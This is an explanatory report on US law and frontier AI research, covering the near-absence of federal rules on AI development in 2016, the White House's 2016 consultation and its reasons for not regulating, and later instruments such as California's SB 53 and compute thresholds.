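# US law and frontier AI research: the absence of federal rules in 2016, the case for and against them, and what has changed since

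## What does it mean to regulate AI development, and who can do it in the United States?

Both federal and state rules govern artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and most of them concern what people do with AI systems. Rules on how companies build those systems are fewer and newer. Congress has never passed a statute that gives a federal agency broad authority over AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted in June 2025. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation in December 2026. Several states have meanwhile written their own laws.

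Development means designing, training and testing an AI system before any release. Deployment means making the system available to users outside the company or laboratory that developed it. A country can regulate deployment strictly while barely regulating development. For instance, it might forbid the sale of untested medical software but let a laboratory build any model it wants.

### AI in 2016 and in 2026

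In 2016 most AI systems were narrow. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, but it could only play Go. Other programs labelled photographs or translated sentences, and each needed its own training. Researchers at companies and universities published most of this work. DeepMind had described AlphaGo's design in a scientific journal two months before the match.

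The leading AI systems of December 2026 are general-purpose models. A single model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. It often finishes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The companies that build these models now publish much less about how they train them. They also use them for a growing share of their own research and have stronger models that they have not released. In 2016, a rule on "AI research" would have applied mainly to people writing papers about narrow programs. The same rule would now also cover a company using an unreleased model, more capable than anything on sale, to help build the next one.

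Federal definitions of AI do little to separate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from simpler AI systems. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set, a definition that includes spam filters. Lawmakers who want to cover only frontier models therefore need another test, and they have usually chosen the amount of computation used in training.

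### Training compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, until the model's outputs fit the data. For a language model the data is text, cut into pieces called tokens that are typically a short word or part of one. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and describes how fast a chip is. A training total has no "per second" in it.)

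Researchers estimate the total with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the work for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which gives 2. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, which gives 4. Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of training text (10^13):

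6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The most important compute figure in US law is 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as much. A developer could reach it by using ten times as many parameters and 1.7 times as much training text.

This estimate is rough and can be too high or too low. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so counting all of them makes the estimate too high. The formula also leaves out whatever the developer does to the model after the main training run, which a legal total may include. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws.

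### When a rule can apply

A legal duty can attach at any of five points in the life of a model.

- Research and training. From 2023 until January 2025, a presidential order required companies that were developing certain large models, or intended to, to report on the training and testing to the federal government.
- Internal use, meaning a developer's own use of its model, whether or not it ever releases that model. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use. The default schedule is every three months. (Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that the statute lists.)
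- Release. Under the same statute a developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.
- Use by others. New York City requires bias audits of the automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion.
- Harm. A person whom an AI system has injured can sue for damages.

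The lines between these stages depend on each law's wording. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to outside testers without having to publish a transparency report. A law can also cover a company before a particular duty begins. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the transparency report is due only at release.

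Duties also differ in how much they restrict developers. The National AI Advisory Committee's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a 2023 guide by a working group of White House advisers, lists ten forms of intervention. A registration rule only requires a developer to tell the government about a large training run, while a licensing rule requires permission before the run starts. Some proposals would require a license for runs above a certain scale. Premarket approval comes later and controls what a company may sell. The Food and Drug Administration uses this approach, and had approved over 500 medical devices that involve AI by the time of the guide. Disclosure rules and audits let the company go ahead but give outsiders something to check. All of these are ex ante regulation, meaning that they apply before any harm has occurred, whereas liability, the duty to pay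 for harm, applies afterwards.

Two people who favour "regulating AI" may agree on very little. One may want a form filed before training, and the other a ban on certain uses of a finished product. The working group complained in its guide that advocates of regulation often fail to specify which harm their proposal would address. It gave the example of a tax on energy-intensive computing, which might suit someone worried about pollution. The same tax could backfire for someone worried about inaccurate AI, because finding and fixing errors also takes computing power.

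### Who can make the rule

A statute is the strongest instrument short of the Constitution. It binds whomever it addresses and stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. It is also the hardest to obtain. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017. By the Congressional Research Service's count, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense legislation. The most expansive, the 2020 act that supplies the definition above, mainly organizes the government's support for research.

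Congress can also pass a statute that leaves the details to an agency. The agency's regulations under that statute bind private parties just as a statute does. The agency "stands in the place of Congress and makes law," in the words of a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The procedure is slow. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. A court can strike down the rule if the agency acted arbitrarily or went beyond its statute, and Congress can overturn it by a fast-track resolution.

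Repealing a regulation takes almost as much work as making it. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that the agency must generally go through the same procedure again. It has to give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that point the other way, and consider people who relied on the old rule. An agency can make or repeal rules only if a statute gives it the authority to do so. An agency with power over medical devices can write rules for AI in those devices, but that power does not extend to the training of a general-purpose model.

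An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only if the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the power to do so. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains this limit in detail. The 2023 order on training reports relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. A president can issue such an order quickly, but a later president can generally revoke it just as quickly. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Had an agency already written the duty into a final regulation, revoking the order would generally not have ended it.

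Agencies also publish guidance that explains how they read a statute or plan to enforce it. Guidance is generally not binding, and an agency can issue or withdraw it without asking for comments. But companies may feel pressure to follow it anyway, and courts sometimes disregard an agency's statement that its guidance is non-binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a case about air pollution monitoring in which the Environmental Protection Agency had labelled its guidance non-binding. The court still agreed to review it, because state officials had to act on it and companies needing permits would be affected.

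Voluntary commitments are weaker still, because a company that promises to test its models can stop testing them. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a widely cited federal standard, is also voluntary. But a legislature can make such commitments legally binding, as California did with SB 53. The major developers had already been publishing frontier AI frameworks, their plans for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, before the law passed. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish such a plan and comply with it, though the companies still write most of the content.

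States need no special grant of power to regulate AI development. They hold the police power, a general authority to legislate for public health, safety and welfare, which the federal government lacks. A state statute can bind a company based elsewhere if the company does business in the state, so a single large state can affect the whole industry. State statutes can change, as federal ones can. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026.

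Courts also make law, and judges have developed most American rules on accident liability case by case. These rules apply to AI developers even if no legislature has mentioned AI, and they bind whoever a court finds responsible. Later courts can revise them and legislatures can override them. It is less clear how well they suit AI. The National AI Advisory Committee's working group noted that this kind of law depends on private parties to sue and provides a remedy only after the damage is done. It also cited the worry that fault is hard to assign when inscrutable code stands between a person's decision and its consequences. The rules have a more basic limit for research inside a laboratory, because usually nobody can sue until someone outside has been harmed.

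### When federal and state law collide

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two main kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. It is implied when courts infer the same result from the structure and purpose of federal law, either because federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because a state rule conflicts with them. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both rules, or if the state rule obstructs Congress's aims. Congress can also set a federal minimum, or "floor", that leaves stricter state laws in force. Preemption requires federal law, and there is very little on frontier AI. In late November, Broadband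 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The commission argues that existing federal law already preempts some state AI rules by implication, but no court had yet ruled on that theory.

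## Which federal laws applied to AI research in 2016, and what did they leave free?

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote that the rise of AI had so far occurred in a "regulatory vacuum." Scherer meant, more narrowly, that very few laws dealt with the particular problems of AI, and that virtually no courts had worked out who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The article makes an exception for a few state laws on autonomous vehicles and drones.

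The description is accurate for training and research, but much less so for products. In 2016 no federal statute or regulation required anyone to report, test or get permission for an AI model because of its abilities or the computing power that went into it. But older laws applied to many products whether or not they contained AI. Driverless cars were covered by the laws on cars, and software that looked for tumours was covered by the laws on medical devices. Congress and several agencies also added to these laws later in 2016, after Scherer's article came out.

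| Rule in 2016 | Who had to follow it | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Federal vehicle safety law | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Sale, and use on public roads |
| State laws on driverless cars | Companies running such cars in that state | Testing and driving on public roads |
| Small-drone rule (Part 107) | Drone pilots and operators | Each outdoor flight |
| Medical device law | Makers of software with a medical purpose | Trials on patients, and sale |
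| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Most businesses | Dealings with consumers, including data collection |
| Common Rule on human subjects | Institutions doing federally supported research | Before and during research on people |
| Export controls | Anyone holding controlled technology | Transfer abroad or to foreign nationals |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Defense Department itself | Before formal development, and before fielding |

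### Cars and drones

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, and they do not need federal approval before selling them. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, confirmed in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 that there was no specific federal legal barrier to selling a highly automated car if it met the existing standards and kept a conventional design. The agency's main power was to enforce a recall after the cars were sold, if the driving software turned out to be defective.

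The policy also set out a 15-point safety assessment that included cybersecurity, privacy, how the car detects and responds to objects, what it does when the system fails, and "ethical considerations." NHTSA asked companies to send a letter for each automated driving system, marking every point as met, not met or not applicable, with a company official's signature beside each one. It wanted the letter at least four months before road tests of a new automated feature began. The assessment was voluntary, so a company that ignored all 15 points in 2016 broke no federal law. The request for letters also could not take effect until NHTSA had finished a separate clearance process for government paperwork.

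Some states were stricter. By Scherer's count, four states and the District of Columbia had approved driverless cars for use on their roads. From September 2014 California required a permit for testing them on public roads, along with a trained driver in the seat and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving cars without a permit, arguing that the cars needed none because a person was monitoring them. A week later California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its test to Arizona, which required no such permit. So there was enforceable law on testing an AI system, but it applied only on public roads, and Uber could still train its driving software and run it in simulation without permission.

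The federal rule for small drones, Part 107, worked in a similar way. It took effect on August 29, 2016. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) required anyone who flew a drone under 55 pounds for non-recreational purposes to hold a remote pilot certificate or be directly supervised by someone who did. The drone had to stay within sight, generally below 400 feet, and could not fly over people who were not taking part. The FAA listed research and development among the uses the rule covered, so a company testing an AI-controlled drone outdoors had to comply. A pilot could be in charge of only one drone at a time, so a laboratory that wanted one person to oversee a swarm would have needed a waiver. But the FAA did not require an airworthiness certificate, only that the pilot check before each flight that the drone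 was safe to fly.

### Medical software and consumer protection

Federal law defines a medical device largely by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. According to FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) actively regulated software that met this definition until December 2016, though it exempted some products by policy.

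The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Most have little to do with AI. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers four of them, which are software for administering a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying test results. The fifth, which mattered most for AI, is clinical decision support software, which recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. It is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, found no clear answer in the statute to what a doctor would need to see if the software drew its advice from "big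 data" in hospital records.

Software that analyses medical images, for example to find suspicious lesions in a CT scan, stayed fully regulated. The FDA can bring some of the excluded software back under regulation, but it must first make findings about matters such as the likelihood and severity of harm to patients, and take public comments.

Suppose a laboratory trains a neural network to recognise objects in photographs. The network is not a medical device, however accurate it is. If a company offers a version of it to hospitals for reading scans, that version becomes one, and the company must meet FDA requirements before selling it, and sometimes earlier, when testing it on patients.

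Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers far more of the economy. It prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against a company that trains a model on data it obtained by misleading people. In 2021 the FTC used it to make Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Section 5 had the same wording in 2016, so the FTC could in principle have sought such an order then. But the FTC would have had no such complaint about the models if Everalbum had been open with its users and obtained their consent. The act also leaves out most nonprofits, probably including OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory.

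In 2016 the FTC was mostly interested in how companies used data. Its January report on big data covered the end of data's life cycle, after collection and analysis. The report proposed no new law, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client summary, *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics*. But the FTC warned that existing statutes, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, could already apply to some uses. A lender could break these laws by using a model to turn down applicants, but they did not require it to get permission to train the model.

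### Human subjects, exports and weapons

The Common Rule, a policy that the main federal science agencies share, governed research more directly. It requires an ethics board to review research on people in advance, and it usually requires the participants' informed consent. But it applies only if a federal agency conducts or supports the research, or if an institution has agreed to follow it more widely. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether this affected the emotions in their own posts. The results caused an outcry when they appeared in 2014, but the journal that published them acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had been under no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The rule also exempted federally funded researchers who worked with existing data, if the data was public or if they recorded it in a way that identified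 nobody.

Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research, and they can apply inside a laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a Commerce Department rule in force from September 1, 2016, covers "deemed exports." If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, that counts as an export to the person's home country. This could have seriously constrained AI laboratories, which employ many researchers from abroad.

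Two exclusions took most academic AI research out of these rules. One covers published technology and software, including material published on a public website. The other covers the results of fundamental research, which the bureau defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers in that area ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. An author can send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, as long as the intention is to make it public. This applies whether or not a journal accepts the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

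One commenter on the draft rule called internet posting a "loophole" because a website could be obscure and nothing specified how long the material had to stay up. The bureau kept the provision. The main exception was certain encryption software, which remained controlled even after publication.

The Defense Department had the closest thing to a rule on AI development. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons as well as their use. Some kinds can go through the ordinary approval process, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks and do not target people. Anything outside those categories needs approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and again before fielding. Before development, these officials must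 ensure that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and minimizes the risk of losing control of the weapon, that there are plans for testing it, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

No civilian rule in 2016 required comparable approval before an AI system could be built. However, the Department of Defense directive bound only the department's own components, so it would affect a private company only through what the department chose to buy or fund. It also excluded unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. Because the directive was an internal policy, the department could rewrite it without Congress, and in January 2023 it replaced the original with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

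### One laboratory, from data to publication

A hypothetical company in 2016 takes no federal money and wants to build a large model that writes captions for photographs. It gathers pictures from the web and from users of its own app, trains and tests the model, and then publishes a paper and the code.

Most of the law applied while the company was gathering data. Section 5 covered what it told the app's users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act could require parental consent if some of those users were under 13. Copyright law applied to the pictures from the web, but what it allowed was unclear. In October 2015 a federal appeals court had held that Google could copy millions of books to make them searchable, but no court had squarely decided whether a company could copy pictures to train a model. A federal computer crime statute prohibited the company from breaking into a protected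 database. The Common Rule did not apply, because the work had no federal funding.

No federal law addressed the next step, training. The company could have used a thousand times more computing power than anyone before it without having to tell any federal office. It did have to consider export controls if foreign researchers worked on the project. The fundamental-research exclusion would normally cover the technology that came out of the work, because the company planned to publish and had accepted no restrictions on doing so. The exclusion did not cover controlled technology the company had brought in from elsewhere to do the research.

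Testing the model on the company's own servers raised no legal question either. If the company had put the model in a car on a California street, it would have needed a state permit. Flying it on a drone outdoors would have fallen under Part 107, and trying it as a diagnostic tool on patients could have fallen under FDA regulation. A bystander injured in one of these tests could have sued under ordinary accident law. Nobody had to test the model for dangerous abilities, and no agency had set a standard for doing so.

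Finally, the company published the paper and the code. Neither needed an export license, though if the code included controlled encryption, the company might have had to notify the government. The company did not have to consider how someone might misuse the model or get anyone's approval before posting it.

Under the 2016 rule, technology or software from research can become subject to export controls once a researcher or company decides to keep it proprietary. If the company had kept its results secret, it would have had to check whether exporting them required a license. That depends on the item, the destination and the recipient, and much ordinary software needs no license for most countries. The provision on proprietary research was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) five years later. It matters more as developers publish less, because the exclusion that covered most AI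 research in 2016 does not cover work a company keeps secret.

### Nuclear and biological research

Federal law was less permissive toward nuclear research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. People often call such information "born secret." The act also requires a license to run a nuclear reactor, including a small university research reactor. These rules are statutory, so they apply no matter who funds the work.

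The act would therefore have bound a privately funded AI laboratory, but only for nuclear matters, such as a model that produced bomb designs. Congress would have had to pass a new statute to treat AI research itself the same way, and courts might have struck down the part on secret information. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No appeals court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the government to enforce the act this way.

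Federal oversight of biology research relied much more on funding. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different sources. The guidelines set levels of physical containment for different experiments and require a local safety committee to review many of them. The riskiest also need NIH approval. An institution that takes NIH money for any such research must follow the guidelines in all of it, including privately funded projects, or risk losing its funding. A company without NIH money did not have to follow them unless a local government made them binding, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977 for recombinant DNA research in the city. An AI version of the guidelines would have bound a university department with the relevant federal grants but not a laboratory with only private funding.

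In October 2014 the White House abruptly paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked scientists doing such work, whether or not they had federal money, to stop voluntarily while the government reviewed the risks. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause put no legal duty on privately funded virus laboratories, but a 2002 statute requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens, including the SARS virus, to register with the government. The regulations under that statute also require advance approval for a few especially risky kinds of experiment.

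Nuclear licensing and pathogen registration both depend on inherently dangerous materials that few people have. AI had no obvious equivalent in 2016. Researchers trained models on the kind of graphics processors that also ran video games, or on computers rented from a cloud provider, and no federal law required them to register the processors or the rentals.

That left funding as the quickest way for a president to restrict AI research. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A funding pause like the one on virus research would therefore have hurt many university groups, but Google, Facebook and OpenAI could have kept training models with their own money.

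## Why did the government decide against new rules in 2016?

The White House studied AI policy for about five months in 2016 and recommended no new rules on AI research. It could not impose broad rules on private laboratories without a statute, but it could have asked Congress for one. Instead, it advised agencies to adapt their existing regulations, hire people who understood the technology, and watch how AI developed.

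### The consultation

On May 3 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced public workshops on AI. The government also set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI under the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on it, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the Social Security Administration.

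OSTP ran five workshops with universities and other partners between May 24 and July 7. The first, in Seattle, covered law and governance, and the fourth, in Pittsburgh, covered safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) also asked for written comments. *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on June 27, gave the public until July 22 to respond in no more than 2,000 words. The 11 topics included the legal and governance implications of AI, and safety and control. Most of the others concerned research, training, data and beneficial uses. OSTP did not ask directly whether the government should regulate AI research, and people could skip any topic. It received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials running the project, released in September.

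### Adapting the rules on products

The National Science and Technology Council published its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 12. In the chapter on regulation, the council dealt mainly with products that contain AI and proposed a way for agencies to think about them.

An agency should first ask which risks AI might reduce and which it might add. If existing regulations cover a risk, the agency should then ask whether they are adequate or need changing. If a change would raise compliance costs or delay useful products, the agency should look for a less burdensome version that keeps the public just as safe and the market just as fair.

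Cars were the council's main example. About one person died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, and experts expected automated cars to do better eventually, so a rule that delayed safer cars could lead to more deaths as well as higher costs. But the council also thought it would be very hard for automated cars to match human drivers, because they would have to handle many rare situations. For instance, a skilled driver might cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, but the ordinary traffic data used to train the software may include no example of that. Carmakers also had no common system for sharing data on near misses. The council wanted the Transportation Department to help companies share such data, and to loosen its restrictions as evidence of safe operation built up.

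This method was much less useful for AI research, which had very little existing regulation to start from. The council did not work through what an agency should do about a risk that no existing regulation covered.

The government had an economic reason to want more research. Private companies tend to underinvest in basic research, because the company pays for all of it but others share the benefits. The council cited estimates that total spending on research and development was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. Officials who believed this had little reason to propose rules that might slow research, and they recommended more federal funding.

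### What the commenters wanted

The council's only direct statement about regulating research was a summary of the comments. It reported a "general consensus" that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time." The wording left room for narrow rules, and for broad ones later. The council did not say how many commenters had discussed regulation or how many had opposed it. Its footnote cited only a blog post by Felten and Lyons.

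The 161 responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) range from detailed policy arguments to jokes. One commenter welcomed "our new arificial overlords", and two others mentioned the film *Terminator*. The responses came from fewer than 161 people, since one man's remarks take up three entries and a student's comment appears twice.

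Several policy groups fit the council's summary. Hagemann (2016), writing for the libertarian Niskanen Center in *Public Interest Comment*, argued that regulators should hold off for the time being. Hagemann distinguished quantifiable risks from pure uncertainty and put a runaway AI in the second category. Hagemann wanted the government to act only when a cost-benefit analysis showed a clear need, because early rules based on hypothetical disasters would discourage investment and delay real benefits. This test is hard to meet for a new kind of danger, since there may be no data on it until after the first serious accident.

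Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, also warned against "alarmist narratives", including the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They wrote for a center at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and wanted policymakers to actively support AI's development. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, called for patience and "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should generally be free to try new technologies without getting approval first.

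Engine, a group that represents startups, asked for a "light-touch" approach and argued that existing law already covered AI well. It objected to the Transportation Department's hint that the department might require approval of self-driving technology before cars reached the road. Engine argued that many AI programs improve with use, so restricting their use could also slow work on safety.

All of these groups were generally skeptical of regulation or worried about its effect on business. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control, is a better test of the council's summary. Its main concern was that an AI system might be too effective at pursuing the goal it was given. If that goal depends on only some of the things people care about, the system will often push the rest to extremes. For example, a delivery system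 told only to minimize travel time would have no reason to obey the speed limit. MIRI also worried that developers racing each other would cut corners on safety.

Yet MIRI recommended against "broad regulatory interventions". It cited experts' uncertainty about the future of AI and the potential near-term benefits of AI research. It wanted the government to encourage technical safety research and, in the longer run, to give developers incentives to cooperate.

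Other people concerned about safety also put research first. In MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a collection of excerpts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to build systems that do not resist being switched off. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead anyone to curtail AI research. But it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

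Some responses fit the summary less well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, wrote about bias, jobs and education. It urged the government to act quickly on all three but took no position on regulating AI research, so including it in the consensus means treating its silence as agreement.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton thought a complex regulatory system was infeasible because AI would change faster than the rules. But it suggested "approval mechanisms for AI research analogous to human subject research". Making such a mechanism binding on private laboratories would have gone further than any civilian federal law on AI at the time. One individual commenter, a software worker, thought the law should require an off switch and independent vetting of AI software, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods.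 Another wanted criminal penalties for letting AI control household devices without proper regulation. A truck driver warned that he would lose his job because of AI research.

The council's summary seems fair to most of the organizations that took a clear position, and MIRI's agreement is especially telling, but it was too strong as a description of all the commenters. These examples are too few to show what share of the 161 opposed regulation, and people who respond to an open call for comments are not a representative sample of the public.

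### The twenty-year forecast

Waiting also seemed safe because the council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It saw "a broad chasm" between general AI and the narrow systems of the day. In a letter at the front of the October report, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years.

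The council's own evidence was more mixed. In one survey it cited, half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" by 2036, only four years earlier. The council also noted that recent progress had surprised experts. On a popular image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015.

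The council was cautious because AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But the council also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which should have made the council less confident in its own forecast too.

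The council concluded from this forecast that concerns about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, should have "little impact on current policy." It argued that in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not these concerns were justified. The government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund research on longer-term ones.

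This was a reasonable argument if dangerous systems were decades away. In 2016 nobody knew how to build one, and officials would have struggled to write a useful safety test for it. But the argument gets weaker as such systems get closer. A government that expects dangerous abilities in 50 years can fund research and wait, while one that expects them within a few years has reason to require tests before a company uses a new model internally.

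President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that fall. He said that government should keep a relatively light touch early in a technology's life while investing heavily in research, and get more involved as the technology matured. He also thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. In a passage that MIRI quoted, he said that if it took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out."

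MIRI called the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable, but Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, was much more critical. He objected that the council had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing rather than to the evolution of the human brain. He thought the council had underestimated AI and so made weak recommendations. The council wanted more openness about some government uses of AI, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He conceded that some people would use that information to build harmful systems, so the government should also look for powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

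The council's forecast that general AI was "very unlikely" by 2036 now looks badly overconfident, though it has ten years left to run. The council defined general AI as matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and the models of December 2026 do not yet do that. But a single model already handles work as different as programming and mathematics, and in 2016 the council thought that decades of attempts to extend narrow AI had made little progress toward anything so general. The government had far less time to prepare than Obama or the council expected.

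### Monitoring in place of rules

The council did not rely on the forecast alone. It made 23 recommendations, and several of them would have helped the government notice if AI was moving faster than expected:

- Agencies should bring in senior technical experts when they set policy on products that contain AI (recommendation 5).
- They should make full use of temporary assignments and staff exchanges to broaden their expertise (6). An existing program already let them borrow people from universities and state governments.
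- The subcommittee should monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones (10).
- The government should also follow progress in other countries (11).
- Industry should keep the government informed of its general progress, including whether it was likely to reach a milestone soon (12).

The last of these was only a request. The council also did not say what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, so an official could have reported one promptly without triggering any test, rule or review.

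At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how they would recognize that general AI was approaching. Some said they would look for a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, and gave the example of a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others expected a single method to replace the separate methods that AI used for different problems. A third group would look for solutions to specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

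Language models can now do all of that translation and write the poetry. Neural networks trained on very large amounts of data have replaced many of the separate methods, and the same model can often work with text, images and computer code. The housework robot is a harder test, but today's general-purpose models handle a much wider range of loosely defined tasks than any system did in 2016.

It is unclear whether the subcommittee ever tracked these milestones. It still existed after the change of president. In the fall of 2018, a federal research program named it on a page of public comments about updating the government's AI research plan (NITRD, 2018). But it does not appear to have published regular reports on milestones. The council had only asked it to consider informing the public, so it may have briefed officials privately.

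### The Senate hearing

On November 30, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses included a founder of OpenAI, a research director at Microsoft and a computer science dean.

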